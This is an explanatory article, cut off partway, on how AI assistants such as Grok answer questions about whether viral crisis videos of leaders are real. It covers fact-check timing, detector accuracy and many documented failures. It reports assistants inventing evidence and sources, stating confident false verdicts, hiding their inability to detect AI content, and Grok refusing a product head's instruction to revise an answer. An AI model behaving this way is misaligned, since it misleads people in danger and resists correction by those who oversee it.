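# How an AI assistant should answer when asked if a leader's viral video is real during a crisis

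## What is a person asking when they ask if a leader's video is real?

During wars, coups and terror attacks, people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok about videos they have just seen. Some of those videos show a president or a general saying something that could make the crisis worse. A leader clip is a video or audio recording of this kind. Some leader clips are deepfakes, in which AI has generated or altered the picture or sound to seem authentic. Others are authentic recordings that somebody has cut, mistranslated or given a false date.

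Some of these videos are real. When South Korea's president declared martial law on late-night television in December 2024, the leader of the main opposition party at first thought the broadcast was a deepfake, as he told Watson, Wright and colleagues in *South Korean opposition leader thought martial law announcement was 'a deepfake'*. The decree was real, and lawmakers had to force their way past soldiers to vote it down.

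In a hypothetical case, a 40-second clip shows the president of country A announcing a strike on country B. An account with 4,000 followers posted it 20 minutes ago, and no official channel carries it. Someone who lives near the border asks an AI assistant if the clip is real.

### The early window

After 20 minutes, probably nobody has published a check of that clip. The border question is hard mostly because it is asked during the early window, the time between a clip's spread and the first published check of it.

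The leader can often end the uncertainty fastest. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainian troops to lay down their weapons. Zelensky posted a video denial minutes after a television station announced that it had been hacked, according to a Wired report in the AI Incident Database. But his government had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake might be coming, so this is close to a best case. An unprepared government might take about an hour to respond, but this is a guess because good statistics on the speed of official denials do not seem to exist.

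Fact-checks, the published findings of professional checkers and newsrooms, take longer. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) tracked 135 false or unsupported stories about the 2022 US midterm elections. Checkers covered only 47% of them, and the median check came out four days after the story first appeared. By then, on average, people had already made 79% of all the posts spreading the story.

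Those were election rumours, and fact-checkers move faster when a video shows a famous person in wartime. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) appeared on the same day as the fake. People claimed that Benjamin Netanyahu's press conference of 12 March 2026 was AI-generated because one frame seemed to show six fingers on his hand. Tuquero, of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, had published a rebuttal by the next day. So it is reasonable to expect a fact-check of a prominent clip within a day. That may be too hopeful for a small account's post about a less famous president, because delays are only known for clips that somebody checked.

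X also has Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate. A note appears under a post once raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and that agreement takes time. For notes written between January 2023 and May 2025, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found a median of 15.3 hours from a post to its first helpful note. The mean was 65.7 hours because some posts went days without one. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives an average of 26 hours and reports that only 9% of notes ever appear, and that they have tended to appear after roughly 80% of a post's engagement has happened.

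In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected requests that X users made to Grok, the platform's built-in assistant, in January and February 2026. Grok replied in a median of 59 seconds. Community Notes, on posts that eventually received one, appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Of 968 posts that eventually received a note, only 55 already had one when the first person asked.

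AI has sped up the writing of Community Notes more than their approval. X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 X's own program was first on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed a note. People still rate the notes, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that they took a median of 6.0 hours to settle an AI-written note and 6.3 hours to settle a human one. X has tested a quicker scoring system, and Social Media Today relays a record of 18 minutes and 20 seconds between a post and its note, which is about the age of the border clip.

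If the clip is authentic, someone waiting for a note on X may never see one, because the platform's rules allow a note to appear only if it labels the post as misleading. Wack and Warren counted 2,981 notes supporting posts in their sample, and X displayed none of them. Professional fact-checkers also seldom confirm claims. In a collection of checks by 39 organisations, about 8% of the verdicts were "true". A missing correction is therefore weak evidence either way, since the video could be genuine or a fake that nobody has checked yet.

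### What "real" can mean

The border resident has asked one question, but the word "real" covers at least five:

- Did AI generate the picture or the voice?
- Did someone alter or cut authentic footage?
- Is the footage authentic but old, mistranslated or wrongly captioned?
- Does the account that posted it belong to the leader or the leader's office?
- Is the event that the clip announces actually happening?

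The answers to these questions often differ. In May 2025, during the fighting between India and Pakistan, Indian accounts shared a video in which the Pakistani army's spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. He had held a news conference that day, and The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* found that the video appeared to splice real footage of it with fabricated material. Anyone who looked up the event, the room and the uniform would have found them genuine. But *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025), published on the Indian site BOOM the next day, reported that the voice was AI-generated and did not match his lips.

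A similar clip from the same conflict supposedly showed India's army chief conceding the loss of four Rafale jets. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn found that the speaker was a different officer, the chief of defence staff. A forensic tool also flagged possible manipulation of the audio from 27.5 seconds onward, so someone who tested only the opening might well have judged it authentic.

Old footage can mislead people even when a perfect deepfake detector would find no manipulation. During the 2026 Middle East war, a clip of Vladimir Putin scolding the West circulated as a new warning, but The Express Tribune traced it to October 2023. The picture and voice were his and the subtitles were accurate; only the date was false. Full Fact's *Fake subtitles show Putin and Erdogan 'warning America' over Israel support* describes an earlier case in which the footage was also old and authentic, but the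 subtitles were invented. One post of the video on X passed a million views.

Where a clip appears doesn't establish whether its content is true. Some copies of the mistranslated Putin video carried a USA Today logo, which anyone can paste on. Genuine outlets can also carry false messages. In the Zelensky case, DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) recounts that hackers got the surrender text into the news ticker of a real Ukrainian channel, so a viewer who confirmed that the channel was authentic could still have been wrong about the surrender. Newspapers can also repeat false claims. Alt News, another Indian fact-checking site, found newspapers that had published the Pakistani spokesman's "admission" as news and later took the stories down.

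A denial also doesn't settle whether a recording is real. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, but investigators found it authentic, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026). He was seeking what researchers call the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing an authentic recording as a deepfake.

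The person may also be asking whether the event in the video happened. Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* describes how the Hindi news channel Times Now Navbharat announced "Indian forces enter into Pakistan" on 9 May 2025. The broadcast was real, but there was no ground invasion. Conversely, a deepfake of country A's president could circulate on the night country A attacks, perhaps because somebody made it to exploit the first reports. The person at the border presumably wants to know whether to wake the children and leave. "The video is fake" doesn't answer that, and a frightened reader may easily take it to mean "there is no strike".

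People mix up these questions themselves. Mohamed read the most-liked comments under a post with a cloned voice of Sudan's army chief, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, supposedly discussing an attack on civilians. Most commenters distrusted the post, but few did so because they had spotted AI. In 16.4% of the coded reasons, the commenter accepted the cloned voice as real but disputed the caption's interpretation of the recording, sometimes arguing quite carefully about the context.

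Wack and Warren sorted the requests that Grok had answered and found that 89.8% asked whether a claim was true, while 5% asked whether an image or video was authentic. The 5% is probably too low, because their search included phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this" but not "is this real", which is what someone would type about a video. Still, the figures suggest that an assistant that checks only whether the recording is authentic will often fail to address whether the claim is true, which is what the person wanted to know.

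### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant has up to three things to work from, and the first is its training. The language model, the program at the core of an assistant, learned from an enormous amount of text and images that its makers collected up to a cut-off date. It may have absorbed a good deal about how country A's president usually makes announcements, but it cannot have absorbed a clip from 20 minutes ago. Its picture of the world can also be out of date. Columbia Journalism Review found that an AI note writer had overlooked Trump's second term when it placed an incident of September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021".

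The second is whatever the user supplies. If that is only a description or a link that the assistant cannot open, it has no video to examine. Even if it receives the file, it may not process the video the way a person watches it. For example, one checking step in X's note-writing program takes in a video as screenshots captured at intervals. Screenshots can reveal a garbled hand or an old backdrop, but they contain no sound and little lip movement, so a cloned voice laid over genuine footage could leave no trace in them. Some systems do process audio, but a user typically can't tell what the assistant processed.

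The third is retrieval, in which the assistant searches the live web or a platform for material to use in its answer. X's note-writing program can search the web and X, open posts and profiles, and fetch images and video. It may also decline to write a note if it finds no adequate source. Retrieval gives an assistant access to information from after its cut-off date, but only if somebody has already published it. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* shows how much retrieval depends on human checkers. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site, published 92 checks and reports during the 2026 war between Iran and the US–Israeli coalition, and by the ceasefire on 8 April Grok had mentioned the site 560 times, in 17 languages. Some fact-checking work does not reach AI systems, since 14.6% of fact-checking organisations in one survey block AI crawlers and another 22.6% do not know whether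 they do.

Early on, there is no such check to find. A search about the border clip would mostly return copies of the clip and strangers arguing over it. An assistant may mistake this lack of results for evidence about the clip. Grok did something like this on 13 March 2026, in a reply that BOOM reproduces. It counted six fingers on Netanyahu's hand, noted that its searches had found no matching original, and called authentic footage AI-generated.

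### Private chats and public replies

Most assistants answer in a private chat. On X, a user can also tag Grok under a post, and the answer appears in the thread for anyone to read. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people do this every day and advises against it for breaking news.

Few people usually see a public reply. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that the median reply had 44 views and no likes. That median covers every sort of request, including jokes, and a reply near the top of a thread about a war could get far more views. The paper also found that people typically asked Grok to verify a post about six hours after it went up. The border resident asks after only 20 minutes, so figures on typical requests may overstate how much information an assistant has at that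 point.

People who ask in public are sometimes performing for other readers. Wack and Warren used an AI model to sort the public requests in their study, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag the bot to mock the person who posted. Someone typing the same words into a private chat has no audience. The assistant can also ask them where they are and what they have seen or heard, and they can come back in half an hour. But if the border resident gets a wrong answer in private, nobody else will see it and object. Other users can do that under a public post, and X's head of product has corrected Grok that way. An answer given there also stays up for readers in both countries, including those who arrive after the facts have changed.

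## How have assistants answered in real crises?

Most of the record comes from Grok, because anyone can collect its public replies on X. Nobody outside the companies can count how often ChatGPT or Claude misled someone in a private chat during a war. Grok has given both false confirmations, which tell the user that a fake or miscaptioned clip is real, and false debunks, which tell the user that an authentic clip is fake. Both are wrong verdicts. A verdict is any answer that calls a clip real or fake, even with a hedge.

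### The fake airport

X opened Grok to all its users in March 2025, and by June they were using it to follow a war between Israel and Iran. After Iran fired missiles at Israel, a man posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, presented it as Tel Aviv's and dared people to check it with Grok. When he asked Grok himself, it called the video "likely fabricated". The post still drew more than 6.8 million views, and people kept asking Grok about the video.

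DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) counted 353 requests about this video and 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies falsely confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, or 34% counting those that placed the damage at another airport. Grok sometimes switched between confirming and denying the damage within the same minute.

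Some replies contained invented evidence. Grok reported that the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" were visible in the video, when the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Other replies attributed the damage to a Houthi missile attack on the airport on 4 May. That attack happened, but the video was AI-generated and unrelated to it.

The Community Note helped almost at once. The earliest screenshot showing the note dates from 2:39 pm Eastern time, and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, although a few replies still called the footage real. It was fairly good at passing on a correction but much worse at answering without one, as an assistant has to do during the early window.

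Grok also said an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv was real, citing reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were accurate, but a report that missiles are hitting a city doesn't show that a particular video was filmed there. Likewise, a video of a leader can fit the day's news and still be fake.

DFRLab also looked at whether Grok could tell which accounts belonged to the Iranian state. Grok said in one reply that an account named Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military, and in another that it was not official. This account and another that Grok judged inconsistently both had a blue tick, which now comes with a paid subscription.

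Grok did better with a rumour about Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general. A 13 June post claiming that he was an Israeli asset and was safe in Israel drew more than four million views. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's replies and found that it consistently abstained, saying it could not verify the claim. That was reasonable, but a better answer would have mentioned that the same author had already posted the claim as an April Fool's joke. Grok may have been more consistent here because the rumour concerned a secret, so there was no scene of destruction to match against the news, but two cases are too few to establish this.

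The airport mistake happened again in the next war. On 8 March 2026, a week after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, an account posted a video of Glasgow's Central Station on fire and captioned it as the result of an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* recounts that Grok first accepted the caption and cited reports of missile debris, and later wrongly called the video a residential fire in Tel Aviv from 2024. Three days before the post, Elon Musk, who owns X, had encouraged people to use Grok to fact-check any post.

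### Netanyahu's proof-of-life videos

During the same war, a rumour spread that Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu was dead. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool found the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. Netanyahu kept appearing on video, and people kept asking Grok if the videos were real.

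The first was his press conference of 12 March, in which he supposedly had a sixth finger. Grok's claim to have counted six fingers got a lot of attention, but Grok gave other users correct answers. The Indian broadcaster NDTV (2026) quotes a reply in which Grok said that he had five fingers on each hand and that the angle created an optical illusion. In another reply, Grok dismissed the death rumours and cited Snopes and the Times of Israel. Grok therefore had access to fact-checks when it answered at least some of the people who asked.

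On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself buying coffee in a café near Jerusalem, joking about the rumours and holding up both hands. Grok told one user that the video was a deepfake and that the event had not taken place. Another reply, which NDTV (2026) also reproduces, began "Yes, 100% sure". Both replies relied on an "original post" that supposedly identified the clip as unreleased AI technology. Netanyahu's own caption contained no such claim, so the post was presumably by a sceptic who had shared the clip, in which case Grok used the sceptic's accusation as evidence that the clip was fake.

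Better evidence appeared the same day. Reuters matched the café's interior to older images, in a report carried by CP24's *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (2026). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1495* (2026) adds that Reuters also verified the date. The café posted its own photographs of the visit. It isn't clear how much of this evidence was online when Grok gave its first answers, so an assistant could reasonably have been unsure at that point, but it had no grounds for being 100% sure.

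*Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes Grok's replies about the café video as contradictory and quotes one that pointed to a static coffee level and unnatural lip movements. *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (The Online Citizen, 2026) quotes commenters who also thought the cup stayed full after a large sip. On 16 March the Tasnim news agency, which Iran's Revolutionary Guards run, published a list of alleged flaws in the video and a result from an AI detector. An assistant that searched the web that day would have found plenty of apparent support for the false claim that the video was fake.

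BOOM sent the café video to a rapid response group at WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video. WITNESS passed it to three independent expert teams. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, reports that the teams ran several detectors on it, which checked for lip movements, face swaps, inconsistent pixels and the way the face moved. None found significant evidence of AI manipulation. Some tools flagged the area around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the strong contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They thought the blurred background and smooth skin probably came from a phone's portrait mode.

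They concluded that the video was "very likely authentic". GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company, also found no sign of AI in the picture or the sound. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results, but they could read the date on the shop's terminal as 2026, not 2024 as sceptics had claimed. So specialists with dedicated tools left some room for doubt about a video that Grok had called fake with complete certainty.

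The café video also came from Netanyahu's own account. Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates AI-generated media, told Chowdhury that he would want far stronger proof to call an official government video fake than to call a random TikTok fake. Grok seems to have done the reverse, since it claimed that a secret AI system existed based on someone's post.

On 16 March Netanyahu posted a third video, in which he greeted people outdoors. Viewers noticed his ring vanish in some frames, which Chowdhury attributes to compression or dropped frames. This time a Community Note appeared under the video, labeling it fake because of the ring. Grok's answers improved in the airport case because it relied on a note, but relying on this one would have led it to call a real video fake.

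The fourth video, on 17 March, showed Netanyahu walking down a corridor with Mike Huckabee, the American ambassador. NDTV quotes Grok's replies to two users, one calling the video satirical AI-generated content with invented dialogue and the other calling it authentic. Huckabee himself responded to the wrong reply, "Sorry Grok. You blew it." The correct reply relied on natural walking, steady shadows and realistic blinking, all of which a good deepfake could also have.

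Journalists presumably picked these replies because they were striking, and nobody seems to have counted all of Grok's answers about Netanyahu the way DFRLab did for the airport. The case shows that Grok could be confidently wrong about a leader's video several times in a week, but we can't infer from it how often a person who asked would have been misled.

### Other authentic footage

Grok had made the same kind of mistake six months earlier, when a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. As authentic video of the shooting circulated on X, Grok called it a "meme edit" and said Kirk was fine, according to *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, an AFP report published in The Star. The X account of Perplexity, a rival assistant, said a day after the killing that Kirk was still alive. Hany Farid, a co-founder of GetReal, had analysed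 several of the videos and found no sign of tampering.

The same article reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Ten leading chatbots repeated false information on news topics at nearly double the rate of a year before. NewsGuard thought a key reason was that chatbots had become less willing to refuse questions. The chatbots were also drawing on live web searches, which can turn up material that propagandists have planted.

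In March 2026, a real video showed fire running along the drainage canals of a Tehran boulevard after Israeli strikes. Grok identified it as a 2017 California wildfire. Users attached notes to its reply and gave it footage of the 2017 fire to compare, and X's head of product told it to revise its answer to match the Community Note. RTÉ reports that it refused, although Grok had taken only about a minute to start using a note on the airport video. Access to a correction evidently doesn't guarantee that an assistant will use it.

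An assistant could also give conflicting answers about the same event. After a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February, some users claimed that the footage came from older attacks in other countries. Grok told at least one person that it showed a 2021 attack on a school in Kabul. But Factnameh's fact-checkers had begun tracing the footage to Minab within hours, and Grok repeatedly cited their findings. ASL19 found that Grok's mentions of Factnameh rose from three on 27 February to 147 the next day and 214 the day after. These counts are the best evidence that an assistant can quickly spread a careful local fact-check, but they don't measure how many other replies got Minab wrong.

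### Before and after a fact-check

Journalists tend to notice the worst answers, but a trial by the British organisation Full Fact was more systematic. From February 2026, its reporters regularly wrote a neutral question about a claim they were checking and put it to several models just before their article appeared and again afterwards. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

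In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. Its published list has 33 entries from before the articles came out and six from after. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 earlier entries, ChatGPT in nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven, and an entry can cover up to four models. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions the models answered correctly, so these counts can't give an error rate.

Many of the mistakes concerned war. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israeli missile defences, and a scene from an Egyptian television series for footage of a blast knocking over an Israeli soldier. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. The closest example to a leader's viral video was an AI-generated clip of Keir Starmer responding to criticism of the British government, which Grok called real.

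In one clear case, a model called authentic footage AI-generated. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake with a video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, which somebody had recirculated with a false caption. False debunks may be more common than this single case suggests. Fact-checkers mostly investigate things that turn out to be false, so Full Fact's questions gave the models few chances to reject something genuine.

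Models often corrected their errors after a fact-check was published. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a Ryanair window corrected itself once Full Fact's article was out, and so did those that had misread a Green Party campaign video. But Grok still accepted the human chain picture, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-generated. When Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, it wrongly added that he was not the mayor.

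OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API, which software developers use to access a model, and so had not tested ChatGPT as most people use it. It also pointed out that the questions linked to social media posts when they could have included the picture or video itself. Google also objected to the use of the API and said that the Gemini models were out of date. It said that the same claims were "consistently debunked" when it tried them on the Gemini website. X did not respond.

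The point about links seems fair, and it limits what the trial can show about a model that has received the video. Still, plenty of real users would paste a link. An assistant that cannot open one should say so, but in these cases the models gave confident descriptions. Google's point about age is also partly fair, since two of its three models came from an older generation, but Gemini 3.1 Pro made serious errors too. Google's retest took place after Full Fact had got in touch, when articles debunking the claims were already online. It suggests that the current website can find a fact-check, but it doesn't show how the website would have answered before one was published.

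### What happens across many requests

For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tried to collect every English-language fact-check request that X users made to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. Their total has changed between versions of the paper. Indicator (2026) reported an estimate of almost 1.4 million, the February 2026 draft has 1,671,841, and the fifth version, from September 2026, has 1,555,275. All three figures amount to thousands of requests a day.

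The revisions matter more for the bots' accuracy figures. In the abstract that accompanied the higher total, *@Grok Is This True?* compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. In the latest version, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Wack and Warren cite it as finding that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap between Grok's agreement rate and the fact-checkers' therefore fell from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4.

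These results look much better than those from the airport or the café, but fact-checkers agree with each other only three times in five, so agreeing with one doesn't necessarily make a bot accurate. The posts were also ordinary ones, many of them about politics or the economy. A bot could match professionals on those and still fail on a new video from a war.

The earlier abstract also reports that versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. So OpenAI and Google are right that the access route matters, but testing through an API doesn't necessarily make an assistant look worse. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite ratings, one true and the other false, to 13.6% of the posts they both rated, so asking a second assistant would have produced a contradiction for about one post in seven.

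These answers can change what people believe. The February draft includes a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which reading an AI fact-check made their beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when told that the answer came from Grok, but not when told that it came from Perplexity. The experiment suggests that a good answer could help, and there is no obvious reason why a wrong one would be less persuasive.

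In Wack and Warren's more recent sample, from January and February 2026, Grok seldom withheld a verdict. Of the 24,439 posts it answered questions about, it judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed answer on 20.0% and declined on 2.1%. Grok was not just agreeing with everyone or doubting everything, since it called 51.4% of the posts with a plain true or false verdict true, and 50.8% of those about war and geopolitics.

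These are Grok's own verdicts, and nobody independently established how many were right. Perplexity's search model, given a sample of them, agreed with 84.2% of the true verdicts and 79.8% of the false ones that it could resolve. The 2.1% may be too low, because the AI model that sorted the replies may have filed some careful, uncommitted answers under "mixed". Even so, the Qaani replies look like an exception. Most of the posts studied were probably easier to check than a clip of a leader in its first hour, so a low rate of abstention isn't a fault in itself. It would be a fault if Grok abstained just as rarely when there was no evidence to find.

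Grok also named a source or included a link in only 30.4% of its answers. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support. Answers that named a source could still be wrong. After the Kirk shooting, Grok identified the wrong man as the gunman and attributed this to CNN and the New York Times.

Most of Grok's answers probably reach the person who asked and few others, so a wrong answer mainly misleads people who wanted to know. If each of the 312 replies about the fake airport had drawn the median of 44 views that Bobek and colleagues found, they would have had fewer than 14,000 views in total, compared with 6.8 million for the video. The true total could be much higher, because a few replies get far more views than the median.

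Newspapers in several countries quoted Grok's replies about the café video, so even people who had never used Grok could read that an AI had called the video fake.

People usually ask Grok about a post before any Community Note is visible, so most of them depend on its accuracy without a note. Grok may also be making notes scarcer. Indicator describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who estimated how the notes programme would have developed without Grok. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below that estimate. Bobek and colleagues found no link between how often people tagged Grok under a post and the post's chance of getting a helpful note, so the effect is uncertain. If it is real, Grok is reducing the number of corrections like those that improved its answers in June 2025.

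### A test in which chatbots did well

The most encouraging result, from July 2026, appears in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question asking whether the event had happened and another that assumed it had and asked why. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access.

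On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. For example, Russian shelling damaged a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise. The chatbots also left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

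Some failures were partial. Meta AI repeated an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and attributed it to a French magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR counted this as a failure, which seems right because a frightened reader may stop after the first line. Google disagreed with the method and said many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

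This test avoided two of the problems with Full Fact's trial, since it used the products people actually use, and newer versions of them. But the task was much easier than judging a clip of a leader in the early window. The questions were in text, so no chatbot had to examine a video. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story, and some of the stories had been around for months. All 15 were false, so a chatbot that answered "that's false" to everything would have scored perfectly, and the test could not have revealed the mistake Grok made about the café.

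No published study seems to have tested current assistants on new clips of leaders, some authentic and some fake. NPR's article describes a working paper that hints at how they might perform. In it, Morgan Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A search is likely to return that mix of sources twenty minutes after the president of country A appears to announce a strike.

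## What can an assistant find out in the first hour?

Twenty minutes after the border clip is posted, an assistant has no fact-check to repeat, but it can examine the file, trace the post and search for reports. Some of these checks are much more useful than others. Finding the same footage in an old broadcast would show within minutes that the clip isn't new, but the assistant might study the president's hands for an hour and still not know whether the clip is real.

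### Looking at the picture

The most popular check is to look for mistakes that AI video generators make, such as an extra finger or an object that vanishes. This doesn't work well because cameras, editors and platforms produce very similar mistakes.

Compression causes many of the glitches that viewers take for signs of AI. To save space, a platform stores most frames of a video as changes from the frame before and discards fine detail, so a ring or a fingertip can smear or disappear for a few frames. Cutting out a pause makes the speaker's head jump, which can look like a generator failing to keep the scene consistent. A hand turned partly away from the camera can show the edge of the palm where a viewer expects a finger, which may explain Netanyahu's apparent sixth finger.

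Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, describe further effects caused by the camera. The picture pulses while the lens tries to focus, fast objects lean sideways because the sensor reads the image line by line, and dim light adds grain. The researchers showed 22 clips, some real and some AI-manipulated, to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists. The volunteers were right 54.7% of the time, almost the same as the 54.5% they would have scored by calling every clip fake. They mistook about a third of the real clips for AI. The specialists did slightly worse than the students. The set of clips was small, but the result gives no reason to think that knowing about AI makes people reliable at spotting fakes by eye.

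Chatbots have had similar trouble. In the summer of 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven of them ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, and who had taken it, where and when. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that only 14 of 280 answers got the place, date and photographer right. GPT-5, the newest model tested, got all three right in just over a quarter of its answers. Every chatbot called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. Sometimes a chatbot accepted a screenshot of a photograph as real but rejected the downloaded file, or the reverse.

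NewsGuard then tested chatbots on fake videos. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 videos of false news stories with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They removed the visible Sora logo with a free tool, uploaded each video to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 95% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. The Decoder presumes the versions were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

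NewsGuard counted refusals to answer as failures, which is harsh because a refusal misleads nobody. But refusals probably explain little of the result, because the chatbots rarely admitted that they couldn't detect AI content. ChatGPT admitted it in 2.5% of the tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated". If that is right, ChatGPT should have told users about this limitation in nearly every test.

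With the logo left in, Gemini recognised every video, while ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the time and Grok 30%. Grok attributed one fake, about Pakistan supplying fighter jets to Iran, to "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist. So the chatbots mostly relied on the logo and did badly when it was removed.

The Tow Center used only real photographs and NewsGuard used only fake videos, so neither test can give a general accuracy rate. But the chatbots doubted some real photographs and accepted some fake videos, so their errors can't be corrected by simply assuming that chatbots are too trusting or too suspicious.

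Newer models interpret images better than those do. The best recent measurement, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Many involve counting objects in a picture or following an arrow. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On the vision questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% by this measure, Gemini 4 Neon 77.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 62.4%.

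Errors in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers. Miscounting alone caused 23%, and most of the miscounts were near misses. A near miss would be harmless in many tasks, but miscounting fingers by one can make a normal hand look like evidence of a deepfake. Partly hidden objects were another recurring cause of mistakes, and fingers often hide each other.

Letting the model think longer barely helped on vision tasks. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort lowered its strict score by only 3.1 percentage points on vision, compared with 42.4 on mathematical and symbolic tasks. If a model misreads the hand, it will presumably base its later reasoning on that mistake, however long it thinks.

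These scores exaggerate how often current models misread ordinary pictures, because the test only includes questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. They also come from still images, and spotting AI in a video is a different skill from counting objects in a picture. I still think they are a reason to distrust any verdict that depends on one visual detail, even from the best model available.

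The picture is more useful as a source of clues. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center test could read out-of-focus text in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them work out exactly where it was taken. An assistant could read the date on a lectern in the border clip, or notice that the flag behind the president belongs to a ministry that moved buildings last year. Someone can then check either clue elsewhere.

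### Automated detectors

A deepfake detector is a program that has learned statistical differences between real and generated footage, many of them invisible to people. It gives each clip a score and labels it fake if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real footage. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which is the probability that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real clip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

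Deepfake detectors that do very well in the laboratory are less accurate on clips that circulate online. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, report that detectors with about 99% accuracy on a standard set of face forgeries from 2019 fell to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. They attribute the drop to newer generators and to the captions, stickers and beauty filters that people add to clips before posting them. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises an earlier test on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, in which no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy.

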